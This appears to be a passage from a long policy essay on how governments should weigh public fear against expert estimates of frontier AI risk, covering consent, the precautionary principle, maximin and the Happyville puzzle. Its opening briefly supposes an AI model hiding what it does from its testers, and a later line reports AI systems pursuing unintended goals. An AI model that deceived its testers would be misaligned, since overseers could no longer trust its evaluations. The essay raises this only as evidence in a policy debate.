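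The accident is evidence that the engineers misunderstand the plant because it is much more likely if they do. Many frightening news stories don't provide this kind of evidence. An AI model is nearly as likely to make up a legal citation whether or not its developers could control a far more capable model, so such an error should not change anyone's mind about catastrophe. But if a model hides what it is doing from its testers after its developers were confident that it would not, people should trust the developers' other predictions about it less, even if the test harmed nobody. Headlines give the public little help in telling these cases apart, but a specialist who dismisses both because nobody died also misses the difference.

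### What a count of deaths leaves out

Signal value still concerns how many people may die, but Slovic and others argue that the public also cares about things that even an accurate estimate of deaths leaves out. A skier and a woman who lives beside a smelter may have the same chance of dying this year. The skier chose the risk, enjoys skiing, and can stop whenever he likes. The woman did not choose the smelter, cannot shut it down, and may get none of the profit. Someone who would spend more to protect her than him may have estimated both risks correctly.

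In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, Kahan uses the example of nuclear waste. Some people are troubled partly by what leaving a growing pile of poison to later generations would imply about their own generation's values. An economist could estimate the chance that future people will find a safe way to dispose of the waste and include that in the calculation. Kahan thinks this misses the objection, because these people object to the act of leaving the waste behind, even if a solution is likely.

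Frontier AI has each of these features to a high degree. A few companies decide what to build and when. Their investors and customers receive much of the benefit, while a catastrophe would also kill people who have never used an AI model. The family below a dam could move away, but nobody could move out of reach of an AI catastrophe. Extinction would be irreversible in a way that even a very large disaster is not, because future generations would never exist and nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

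Cost-benefit analysis can account for some of these values. If people would pay twice as much to avoid a risk they did not choose, an analyst can double the value of each life that a rule protects from such a risk. But the analyst has to find out whether the right multiplier is two or twenty, and surveys like Sunstein's arsenic experiment are an unreliable way to do it. The analyst also risks counting the size of a catastrophe twice, because an estimate of expected deaths already includes it. The argument from values gives regulators a reason to spend more on some dangers than the death toll alone would justify, but it does not establish how much more, and a government that wanted to spend a thousand times as much would need a different argument.

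### Judging the people in charge

Few people can check a risk estimate for a frontier model, but most have some practice in judging whether to believe somebody. They can ask whether the company that built the model would profit from a low estimate, whether it kept its earlier promises, whether outsiders can inspect its work, and what would happen to its managers if they were wrong. A person who tells a pollster she is worried about AI may be basing that worry on her answers to these questions. The sociologist Brian Wynne reached a similar view of public attitudes to genetically modified crops.

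If someone fears an AI catastrophe because she distrusts the companies, a lower risk estimate from people she does not trust will do little to reassure her. Inspectors with the power to stop a launch might reassure her even if nobody's estimate changed. Probability neglect gives no reason to expect that effect unless the inspectors make the outcome less frightening. A policymaker who attributes public fear to distrust would examine whether the distrust is deserved instead of trying to correct the public's estimate of the danger.

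But distrust is weak evidence about the size of a danger, because a company's honesty doesn't determine whether its product is safe, and even an honest company can build something dangerous that it does not understand. Inferring danger from distrust is especially difficult with AI because some of the warnings come from the companies themselves. A person who distrusts them might decide that the danger is worse than they admit or, like Hammer, that they exaggerate it.

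### Asking the people who bear the risk

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette made a case for public involvement that does not depend on the public judging well. In *Risk and Rationality* (1991), she argued that people who would bear a risk created by others have a claim to free and informed consent, as patients do in medicine. A surgeon who knows that an operation is safe and would benefit the patient still needs her consent. If she refuses out of fear, he may try to persuade her but may not operate. She has this claim because the body is hers, regardless of how much she knows about biology.

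On this view, the companies that build frontier AI need the public's permission even if their risk estimates are right. Sunstein's defense of experts, as Kahan describes it, is that they give people the protection they would choose if they could think the matter through. A doctor who treated a patient without consent could not ordinarily rely on that defense. Sunstein also suggested that officials who want to calm the public about a very unlikely danger may do best to "change the subject", because even reassuring discussion tends to raise alarm. This may well be good psychology, but it is incompatible with informed consent, which requires telling people about the risk.

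The comparison with medicine fails when the risk is shared, because a patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else from having one. If every person had a veto over frontier AI, one refusal would stop it for everybody, and the same rule would have stopped railways and electricity. People waiting for a drug that AI might help find also have a claim, and nobody asked them whether they accept the delay. Sunstein favors giving people information and letting them decide. A critical review of his book *Risk and Reason* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists disclosure among his alternatives to regulation, along with economic incentives and contracts between industry and government to reduce risk. Disclosure works for a cigarette packet, but a warning label on a frontier model does nothing for people who never use it.

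So consent to a shared risk has to come through some collective procedure, such as a law, an election or a body of citizens like those convened in later trials of deliberation. These procedures give each person less say than a patient has over their own treatment, and defenders of consent usually add that anyone who imposes a risk should have to compensate the people it harms. Compensation is a safeguard for ordinary accidents but not for extinction, which would leave nobody to pay or be paid. This strengthens the case for asking people beforehand, but an elected government that listens carefully and then permits the technology may have met the demand for consent, even if most people remain worried.

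### Values or errors of fact

So far the argument has treated the public as a single body with one opinion. Yale law professor Dan Kahan, with Paul Slovic, Donald Braman and John Gastil, argued in "Fear of Democracy" that the best-known conflicts over risk, such as those over guns, climate change and nuclear power, divide the public. They were reviewing *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein's book on how mental shortcuts inflate fear. They asked why people disagree so much if everyone uses the same shortcuts, and why people's opinions on unrelated dangers are correlated.

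Kahan and his co-authors answered with the theory of cultural cognition, which holds that people tend to form beliefs about danger that fit their picture of a good society. The theory sorts people along two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian. A person who admires business leaders and free markets will tend to doubt that industry is poisoning a river, because a rule against it would imply that the leaders are incompetent and the market has failed. An egalitarian who already sees industry as a source of injustice will readily believe it. They called this model the cultural evaluator, to contrast it with economists' "rational weigher" of costs and benefits and with the "irrational weigher" they found in Sunstein and Breyer.

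On this model, if a fear expresses a view of the good society, an official who treats it as a miscalculation is replacing the citizens' view with his own or his profession's. Kahan allows that specialists know more about the size of dangers, but he says they have "no special insight on the cultural values society's laws should express". In his example of gun control, some people hate the idea of having to rely entirely on the state to defend their families, and a statistical analysis showing that a handgun ban would save lives does not address that objection.

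Sunstein replied in the same journal with "Misfearing" (2006). He accepted that people's worldviews shape their beliefs about danger, but denied that this was a rival to his own account. People take beliefs from those around them and let their moral and political commitments color their judgments of fact. He argued that both habits are forms of limited rationality and produce mistakes, as other shortcuts do. He agreed that a democratic government must respond to people's values, but said it need not respond to their factual errors, even when their values shaped those errors.

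Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, replied that Sunstein had conflated whether mental shortcuts can explain cultural cognition with whether the beliefs it produces should guide the law. They answered no to the first question and only "sometimes" to the second. They admitted they were ambivalent about when such beliefs deserve respect, and said that if they had seemed to think democracy must honor every culturally based fear, however wrong the facts, they had overstated their position.

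Before the review appeared, Kahan (2005) had also conceded, in *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, that the best defense of cost-benefit analysis might be its blandness. If quarrels about risk are about whose way of life the law should honor, then talking about dollars and deaths may keep the peace by hiding what is at stake. He did not want to accept this, but called himself "very uncertain and ambivalent". The defense is odd because practitioners of cost-benefit analysis would have to keep it to themselves.

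Both sides ended up agreeing that governments should respect people's values but need not respect every false belief. They still disagreed about how often a fear reflects a value rather than a false belief, and about who gets to decide which it is. Kahan's group spent the next ten years testing one part of this disagreement. If cultural cognition were a lazy shortcut, people who think hard should show less of it. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016) instead reports that, across several surveys, the people most inclined to careful reasoning were the most divided over climate change, fracking and the carrying of concealed handguns.

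In a related experiment, people interpreted a small table of invented results. When the table was about a skin cream, fewer than half got it right, and those who were better with numbers did better whatever their politics. When the same kind of table was about gun control and crime, being good with numbers helped people a great deal if the right answer suited their political side, but little or not at all if it did not.

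The effect is strongest in reflective, numerate people, which is evidence against the view that the public errs because it does not stop to think. That does not mean the public's beliefs deserve more weight, because a clever person who uses her skill to protect a conviction may be further from the truth than a careless one. The finding is a bigger problem for Sunstein's proposal to rely on experts, who are reflective and numerate themselves. Kahan and Slovic thought that worldviews affect experts' assessments as well. Training and peer review may protect specialists within their own field, but these experiments did not test that.

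In a study of public opinion on nanotechnology, the engineering of very small structures, about 80 percent of participants had heard little or nothing about the subject, yet nearly 90 percent had a view on whether its risks would exceed its benefits. Feelings influenced those views more strongly among people who already knew something about nanotechnology, and among those the researchers had first given information. Kahan takes this as a sign that people need information before they can learn from their feelings where their values lie. But people may equally have been bending new information to suit their first reaction, and he says the study does not settle the question.

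It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI. Most American adults share the worry, so it cannot simply be a marker of one cultural group, and the theory has less division to explain than it does with guns. That could change if the parties take opposite sides on AI regulation. Climate change, for example, became more divisive over time.

### Manufactured fear, prejudice and other countries

Companies and campaign groups can stir up fear to serve their own interests, and a government that treats all concern as a signal gives them a reason to do it. This weakens some arguments for listening to the public more than others. Manufactured fear is poor evidence that an institution is untrustworthy, unless the institution itself caused the fear. It may still reflect real values, since a campaign can draw attention to an unfairness that people would condemn anyway. People also keep their claim to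 consent, just as a patient frightened by a rival clinic keeps her right to refuse treatment. But consent is supposed to be informed, so she now needs better information. Companies that spread false reassurance also undermine informed consent.

Prejudice is harder for this position to deal with because it is a kind of value. Kahan asks whether a patient should be able to learn that her surgeon has HIV. The risk is smaller than many other surgical risks that patients accept calmly. Research by his group found that people with a hierarchical outlook worry more about it, and he thinks the fear may express condemnation of the people whom the public associates with AIDS. His general answer is that emotions such as grief, fear and disgust express value judgments about their objects, and that these judgments can be wrong.

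That answer requires somebody to decide which fears are unjust. If officials decide, the experts Kahan excluded return as moral authorities. Democracies already have a partial remedy in courts and constitutions, which stop majorities from acting on some motives, though Kahan thinks no set of procedures can guarantee a just result. The problem looks milder for frontier AI than for surgeons with HIV, since rules would mostly restrict companies and engineers, who are not a despised minority. It would be more serious if fear of AI turned into fear of the foreigners who build it.

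The democratic argument faces its hardest case when voters are only a small share of the people affected. American adults make up about 3 percent of the world's population. If their government permits a dangerous model, people in Kenya and Peru face the danger without having had a vote. A Kenyan clinic may also have to wait for a useful model that the government holds back because of American polls. The argument from consent applies across borders, so taken seriously it would require asking everyone. In practice, that means governments negotiating with each other, and many of them do not ask their own people.

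A defender can reply that the two wrongs are unequal. A country that refuses to export a risk leaves others roughly where they were, while a country that creates one exposes them to a new harm. Most people accept a similar distinction between failing to help and causing harm. This distinction supports giving foreigners a stronger voice against frontier AI than in favor of it. But it also assumes that the status quo is safe, which is hard to defend to a parent whose child has a disease that nobody can treat yet.

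## The case for precaution when no probability can be trusted

People who want to correct public fear need a sound estimate of the danger, and people who defend public concern need it to carry useful information. A third group thinks governments should be careful with frontier AI whatever the public feels. They argue that nobody has a reliable probability of catastrophe and that the possible loss is enormous, so a regulator who waits for a trustworthy number may act too late. Most of them appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm.

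### Weak and strong versions

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, counts more than twenty definitions of the precautionary principle and traces it to West Germany in the 1970s, when planners faced acid rain and a polluted North Sea. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Under it, when damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of "full scientific certainty" is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This version is weak because it removes one excuse for delay without requiring anyone to act. It also covers only cost-effective measures and does not specify who bears the burden of proof.

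In 1998, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed a stronger version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference center in Wisconsin. They wrote that people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even before science has fully established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof. Their statement does not mention cost or require that the harm be serious. Four years later Brent Blackwelder, the president of Friends of the Earth, told a Senate committee that governments should prevent a risky activity until science shows that it will do no damage. Kaivanto points out that this is a higher standard of proof than American courts require for a criminal conviction.

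Under the Rio version, scientific disagreement about the danger would not alone justify a government's decision not to require safety tests for frontier AI. Under the Wingspread version, a company would have to show that its model is safe. Blackwelder's version would in practice ban the model, since no test can prove that a system with so many uses will never cause a disaster.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) takes a middle position. Officials may invoke the principle once they have identified a possible danger and a scientific evaluation has failed to settle how large it is. Their measures must be proportionate to the level of protection society has chosen, take account of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and change with the evidence. Officials should not aim for zero risk, though a total ban is sometimes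 the only adequate response. They may require a producer to prove that a product is safe in some cases, but not as a general rule. They may also fund research or decide not to act.

### A rule against every option

Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including the cautious one. They forbid releasing a powerful AI model because it might cause a disaster, but they also forbid withholding it because it might help stop a pandemic. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, finds the same problem in research on dangerous viruses, which might prevent the next pandemic or cause it.

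In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein suggested that the strong precautionary principle seems to offer guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. Someone who overlooks the patients waiting for a drug that AI might help develop will think the principle clearly rules out AI. Strong precaution could therefore bring back the bias its supporters hoped to avoid.

In the same book, Sunstein still proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", which applies only when a harm might be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. The principle excludes most of the dangers that governments regulate. It does not resolve the conflict over AI if doing without AI might also be catastrophic.

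In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel tries to remove the conflict. He builds each version of the principle from a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution, and requires it to be proportional, by which he means consistent and efficient. A consistent version never recommends against its own precaution. An efficient version prefers the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

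A precautionary principle that requires a ban whenever mass deaths are possible contradicts itself when applied to frontier AI. Banning frontier AI might lead to mass deaths too, if a pandemic came that AI could have stopped, so the principle would also rule out the ban. A government could fix this by requiring better evidence of harm, such as a mechanism supported by experiments, and then checking whether both dangers still qualify. Or it could choose a milder precaution, such as testing models before release. Testing might delay a useful model by some months, but it is much less likely than a ban to lead to millions of deaths.

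### Choosing the least bad worst case

Another repair replaces the vague instruction to be careful with an exact rule called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a regulator can let a company release a new model now or require it to pass strict tests first. The table gives each outcome a value in arbitrary units and assumes that the tests catch every model that would escape human control.

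| Option | Model is controllable | Model is not controllable | Expected value if the chance of losing control is 0.1% | Expected value if it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −10,000 | 89.9 | −1.0 |
| Test first | 60 | 0 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

Maximin favors the tests whatever the probabilities, because their worst outcome is 0 and the worst outcome of immediate release is −10,000. Expected value favors immediate release if the chance of losing control is 0.1 percent and the tests if it is 1 percent. The two options have equal expected value at about 0.4 percent.

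In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended maximin only under conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice. The chooser must have no reliable probabilities, must care little about gains above her guaranteed minimum, and must risk an unacceptable outcome if she gambles. Gardiner added that the disaster must be a realistic possibility. In his example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds would be foolish to risk the bullet for an extra $50.

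Whether Gardiner's conditions hold in the table depends largely on what the 40 units lost by testing stand for. A society can do without slightly better office software for a year, but if the 40 units are a treatment for a common cancer, people care a great deal about the gain and the conditions no longer hold.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about precaution. Using examples from navigation, the paper argues that several different practices together match those intuitions better, and that no one can rank such practices by strength. Slowing down in fog and keeping well clear of a reef are both cautious, but neither is a stronger version of the other. A regulator might similarly need tests, secure storage and gradual release without having to decide which is most precautionary.

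Phillips-Robins raises the more practical problem that no real policy rules out the worst case. Suppose the tests in the table miss one dangerous model in ten. Both options then have a worst outcome of −10,000, so maximin gives no reason to test, even though testing would prevent nine in ten catastrophes. If the chance of losing control is 1 percent, testing still has an expected value of about 49, compared with −1 for immediate release.

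*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) offers a way around this. It bases precaution on risk avoidance rather than on a dislike of unknown probabilities, and allows versions that give the worst case extra weight without ignoring the other outcomes. A regulator who reasoned this way would value the imperfect tests, much as the man below the dam valued repairs at more than their expected value. But to apply the extra weight, she would normally need at least a rough probability.

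### Whether a probability can be missing

Gardiner's argument works only if probabilities can be unavailable, a condition called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. Milton Friedman rejected the distinction, arguing that people act as if they assigned a probability to every event. Phillips-Robins applies this argument to regulators, who can refuse a bet but cannot avoid choosing a policy. A regulator who used expected value and allowed immediate release in the example above would be acting as if the chance of disaster were below one in 250, even if he said that nobody could know the chance.

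Sunstein answered Friedman's argument in 2024 by arguing that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but the dogs still face real uncertainty. He asked whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within fifty years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and doubted that anyone had a basis for an answer.

He thinks regulators rarely know so little, and that a range of possible outcomes is often enough to make a decision. If some use of AI would cost society $500 million and bring benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, banning it would be a mistake whatever the probabilities. For catastrophes, he wants regulators to ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much people would lose by avoiding it. He accepts that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean giving up extraordinary gains. A society that applied maximin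 to every uncertain catastrophe might have nothing left to spend on dangers that are very likely.

Sunstein concluded that strong protective measures against AI, climate change or a pandemic are reasonable when the catastrophe is genuine, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If people end up taking too many precautions, he wrote, "so be it". This is compatible with his wish to correct public fear of small cancer risks, because he had probability estimates for those risks.

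Phillips-Robins thinks the way to fix bad estimates is to make better ones, because the intuitions behind precaution are prone to the same biases. He admits that expected value can mislead when the stakes are extreme. He cites Richard Posner, a federal judge, who put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion or more. By that estimate, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth $600 million, and a speculative program could rank above one that was almost sure to save thousands of lives. Phillips-Robins therefore wants agencies to start with the numbers and then also defend the policy in words.

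The dispute has little practical effect on many decisions, because the regulator only needs to know which side of a threshold the probability is on. In the example, the regulator does not need to know whether the chance is 2 or 20 percent. The dispute matters more for frontier AI, because specialists' forecasts fall on both sides of the one-in-250 threshold.

### Rules for the technology itself

In the 2024 law review article *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin make a legal case for applying maximin to AI, which means choosing the policy with the best worst case. They argue that regulators should do this now because AI's benefits are as uncertain as its harms, hundreds of experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe, and the uncertainty may take decades to resolve. They want rules for the technology itself, starting in research and development, as well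 as for uses such as lending and policing.

They answer the objection that precaution would sacrifice great benefits by saying that regulation need not mean a ban and that many of the benefits also bring harms, such as economic growth that puts people out of work. People may still care a great deal about these mixed gains. Their better argument is that avoiding extinction may be worth giving up even enormous gains, because human life is already valuable and people will go on inventing things without super-capable AI. But this argument drops Gardiner's condition that the chooser cares little about the gains, and relies entirely on the size of the loss.

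Arbel and colleagues also suggest that a government could relax its rules if AI were needed against an asteroid or an exceptionally deadly pandemic. In a footnote, they respond to the objection that it might then be too late to develop what was needed, arguing that this risk cannot justify having no rules at all.

Finally, they argue that later generations can always choose to speed up. Kaivanto recounts a more exact version of this idea from economics. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied when society should allow irreversible development of wilderness. If people will learn more about the land's value, waiting has a value of its own because it keeps both choices open. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is similarly hard to undo once people have downloaded them. But the value of waiting is limited and depends on learning something in the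 meantime, so a pause during which nobody studied the danger would only cause delay.

### Precaution and innovation

European industry groups have campaigned since 2013 for an "innovation principle" to accompany the precautionary principle. Its weak form requires officials to fully assess how a rule would affect innovation. Its strong form allows new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. Kaivanto argues that the strong forms of the two principles conflict because their supporters refuse to trade off safety or innovation against anything else. A regulator can follow both weak forms by considering the loss from stopping a harmless technology and the damage from allowing a harmful one.

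He uses signal detection theory, which describes how to decide from noisy evidence whether something is really there. The regulator should restrict a technology if the evidence is more than L times as likely when the technology is harmful as when it is harmless, where

L = (chance that it is harmless / chance that it is harmful) × (cost of wrongly restricting it / cost of wrongly allowing it)

In the table above, wrongly holding back a controllable model costs 40, and wrongly releasing an uncontrollable one costs 10,000. If the chance of harm is 1 percent, L is 99 × 0.004, or about 0.4, so the regulator should require tests even if the evidence is mildly reassuring. If the chance is 0.1 percent, L is about 4, and she should wait for evidence that points fairly clearly to danger. Kaivanto gives the technology a red light when L is so low that almost any evidence would lead to restriction,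 and a green light when L is so high that almost none would. In between, he would wait and monitor.

If scientists cannot tell harmful technologies from harmless ones, even a slight imbalance in expected costs is enough to decide whether to ban or allow a technology. Kaivanto thinks this could explain polarization. People who no longer trust the science rely on their own view of the costs, and some conclude that AI needs no restrictions while others want to shut it down.

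The formula includes the chance that the technology is harmful, which many advocates of precaution say nobody knows. Kaivanto accepts that the formula requires it. He thinks the precautionary principle makes up for the scientific convention of limiting false alarms to 5 percent regardless of the consequences of a mistake. If scientists and officials all combined probabilities with the consequences of mistakes, he writes, they would not need the principle.

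His framework works best in regulatory sandboxes, where firms run small, supervised, time-limited tests of new products and officials learn the costs of mistakes. He thinks general-purpose AI models do not fit, because nobody can list all their possible uses or, therefore, estimate the costs. He also expects interest groups to dispute every value in the formula. For frontier AI, then, the framework shows what people disagree about but cannot supply the values for the formula.

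Researchers at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, argue that the same uncertainty makes precaution the wrong approach. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) criticizes rules like the European Union's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by expected risk and imposes the strictest testing on the riskiest. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that such rules assume officials know what might go wrong. In her view, some harm is inevitable because the outputs of generative models vary endlessly and people use them in unpredictable settings. She prefers rules for particular uses, together with insurance and other ways to compensate for harm after it happens. AEI also warned that precautionary rules may delay benefits while giving the public a false sense of security.

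In the AEI interview *Regulating AI*, Howell suggested borrowing from the way communities manage shared resources. The economist Elinor Ostrom studied such arrangements, in which the people who use a fishery or pasture make and enforce the rules themselves.

Howell is right that tests find only the dangers that somebody thought to look for. But insurers need some idea of the odds to set a premium, and insurance, like any compensation, is no use against extinction. Her proposal suits the many smaller harms that AI will cause, but precaution is meant for the few harms that nobody could repair.

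### Numbers without a method

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose restricting AI development, but they argued in detail in 2024 that nobody has a usable probability of extinction from AI. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, starts from the idea that a government has to justify any limit on people's freedom. They argue that it should not base a limit on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so an official who relies on a forecast must be able to explain where the number came from.

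Car insurers can estimate risk from past accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, because the same physics applies to both. Nobody has a comparable theory of technical progress and government. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call their estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

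Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record doesn't show that her estimates of extinction risk are reliable, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction and errors about rare events barely affect ordinary scores. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and so exaggerates every smaller danger. If the two answer different sets of questions about events of every likelihood, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first to score reliably better under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another common rule.

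The conclusion that nobody could detect the exaggeration is too strong. Suppose an accurate forecaster and one who exaggerates answered the same thousand questions about events with a true chance below 1 percent. If those chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1 percent, about five of the events would happen, while the exaggerating forecaster's answers would imply ten. The accurate forecaster would have the better logarithmic score roughly nine times out of ten. A tournament could ask that many questions, but it would test skill only on rare events that resemble past ones, so the point that extinction is unlike anything else still stands.

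Someone who accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's argument might turn to maximin, but they want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger, and to adopt policies that do good even if the risk is negligible. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. They also fear that large made-up numbers would lead governments to take drastic measures, because even a 1 percent chance of billions of deaths seems to justify almost anything.

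In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), Tokson replied that their rule about controversial beliefs would invalidate much existing law. He also argued that forecasters can estimate the probability of each part of an extinction scenario and multiply the estimates together. Machines already outperform people in some fields, AI systems have pursued goals their designers did not intend, and humans have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. These precedents are relevant, but multiplying the estimates also compounds their uncertainty. If each of three parts could plausibly have a probability of 5 to 50 percent, the product could be anywhere from one in 8,000 to one in eight.

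A better reply, posted by one reader of AI as Normal Technology, is that if the forecasts are too unreliable to justify restrictions, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. The reader agreed that policies should do good even if the risk is negligible, but asked why they should not also have to do good if the risk is high. Requiring policies to meet both conditions would count against a total ban, which would do great harm if the danger were tiny, and against leaving companies alone.

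Narayanan and Kapoor can still say that whoever limits freedom must justify it. But people exposed to the danger could demand the same of the companies, and Shrader-Frechette's argument about consent puts the burden of justification on whoever imposes a risk on others. The lack of a reliable probability does not settle who has to justify themselves. The two sides draw opposite conclusions from it largely because they already disagree about that.

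### What sets precaution off

Nearly every version of the precautionary principle requires some evidence of danger, since otherwise any imagined disaster would trigger it. Gardiner required the threat to be realistic. Phillips-Robins objects that nobody can set a threshold for this without using probabilities, and that the threshold has to vary with the danger. He suggests that a 0.01 percent risk of an accident at a nuclear plant might be acceptable even if a 0.001 percent risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory is not.

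To justify precaution, the European Commission requires a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible and gives reasonable grounds for concern. It says officials should consider the views of a credible and reputable minority of scientists. Warnings about AI would probably meet this standard, because many respected specialists have made them. Others might read the standard more strictly, as a World Trade Organization panel did when it ruled against European bans on genetically modified crops.

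The Commission's guidelines give public concern a role, but they don't treat it as evidence of danger. The Commission calls choosing an acceptable level of risk "an eminently political responsibility" and accepts that a society may pay more to protect what it values most. It also wants officials to consider whether the public would accept a measure. Under these guidelines, a government could order a study of AI risk because most adults told a pollster they were worried, but it could not restrict AI for that reason alone.

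Gardiner's conditions give the public's values a larger role. Maximin applies only when people care little about the gains they would give up and cannot accept the loss they would risk. Specialists can describe the gains and the loss, but how much they matter depends on what people value. Anyone who argues for caution on Gardiner's terms therefore has to find out what the public wants, even after setting its fears aside. Asking only whether people are worried about AI does not measure this, and it would be more useful to ask how long they would wait for a new medicine in return for safer models.

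## Should government act on perceived or estimated risk?

Suppose specialists agree about a danger, the public does not believe them, and neither side will change its mind. Advocates of the technocratic view would have the government act on the estimated risk. For people who treat public concern as a democratic signal, the answer depends on why the public disagrees. The economist Paul Portney isolated this choice in a puzzle, *Trouble in Happyville* (1992), which asked readers to imagine that they ran environmental protection in a town of 1,000 adults.

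Happyville's drinking water contains a natural contaminant that every resident believes may be causing the town's above-average cancer rate. Each resident would pay $1,000 a year for a system that removes it. The director has hired the ten best risk assessors in the world, some of whom work for a group that campaigns against environmental cancer. All ten find no sign that the substance causes cancer, even at doses far above what the residents drink, and would stake their reputations on its being harmless. The director has explained this well and often, but the residents distrust all government officials and are still frightened.

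Portney asked what annual benefit the director should record for removing the contaminant. Economists usually measure a benefit by what people would pay for it, which gives $1 million, but the system would prevent no cancers, which suggests zero. He then supposed that a company had put the contaminant in the water, that the $1,000 figure came from a survey, and that someone had sued the company. He asked whether a reader who had answered $1 million would make the company pay $1 million a year in damages.

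If the residents' willingness to pay measures the benefit of cleaning the water, it should also measure the harm of polluting it. The company would then have to pay for a cancer risk that nobody can find. One possible objection is that people may spend their own money on a mistaken fear but may not make someone else pay for it. Rules for frontier AI resemble the pollution lawsuit more than the original cleanup puzzle, because companies and their customers would pay much of the cost.

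One option is to separate the $1,000 a resident would pay for the system into her belief about the risk and the value she places on avoiding cancer. If she thinks the system removes a yearly cancer risk of one in 10,000, she values avoiding the cancer at $10 million. A director could keep the $10 million, which is hers to decide, and replace her risk estimate, which is a question of fact, with the assessors'. If they put the risk at one in ten million, the benefit to her would be $1. Sunstein and Kahan's group both ended up accepting this division between values and factual errors.

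Susan Dudley, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, and Brian Mannix object to regulators replacing consumers' judgments with their own. Law & Liberty's *Can Behavioral Economics Justify the Unbound Regulator?* quotes their view that an honest analysis reports what consumers think, not what a regulator believes they should think. They argue that the government does not overturn elections when voters are biased, so it should not rewrite what people would pay. But whether a chemical causes cancer is a factual question that a vote cannot settle, unlike who should govern. Their argument is stronger when the regulator's own figure is a guess, because she would then be replacing one opinion with another.

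### Why a skeptical regulator might still clean the water

A director who is sure the water is harmless may still have a reason to treat it. *Regulation in Happyville* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) models two kinds of director. The "populist" director maximizes welfare using the citizens' pessimistic beliefs, so she may well install the treatment system. The "paternalistic" director uses her own beliefs, but she may also install it because she has to account for how citizens respond to government policy.

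Suppose each resident spends $300 a year on bottled water for drinking but still worries about the tap water used for cooking and washing. Treatment costs $200 a head, and once it starts, residents stop buying bottles. The director thinks the treatment has no health benefit, but she approves it because it saves the town $100 a head. She would refuse if it cost $400, while the populist would approve it at any price up to $1,000. If residents distrusted officials so much that they kept buying bottles, the director would have no reason to approve the treatment even at $200.

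The same reasoning applies to the travelers who drove instead of flying after September 11. An official who knew that flying was safer might pay for a visible security measure that stopped no terrorists, if it got people back onto planes without making their trips longer.

Real people, unlike Happyville's residents, do not all share the same fear. Salanié and Treich (2005), in *Designing a public regulation when risk perceptions differ*, treat such disagreement as a basic feature of risks that authorities have trouble resolving, perhaps because they lack credibility. In Happyville, a resident who trusted the tap water would gain nothing from the treatment but would still have to pay her share.

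Johansson-Stenman's work covers more kinds of policy. Johansson-Stenman (2003), in *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?*, assumes that policy should serve people's expected welfare even where that conflicts with their preferences, and accepts that this is sometimes paternalistic. He still finds that perceived risk matters, because fear is a form of suffering and because people's beliefs affect what they buy. Johansson-Stenman (2008), in *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food*, derives rules for public spending to reduce a risk, taxes that correct people's mistakes, and information that costs money to provide.

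Correcting for misperceived risk can also mean encouraging more caution. People who underestimate the harm from junk food eat too much of it, and a "fat tax" can bring their purchases closer to what they would choose if they knew the risk. Information can be worth providing even if it saves no lives, because it reduces both fear and wasted precautions. In Happyville, however, the director has already tried information, and it failed.

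These models give regulators of frontier AI a reason to study how fear changes people's behavior, which polls about worry seldom measure. A patient who refuses an accurate diagnosis because an AI made it is like the resident who buys bottled water, and a safety rule that won her trust would help her even if the AI had been safe all along. Fear of extinction probably changes purchases less than fear of a bad diagnosis, since nobody can escape a catastrophe by declining to use the product. The models' argument for acting on fear of extinction therefore rests mostly on the suffering that fear causes.

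### A rule that costs $30 billion

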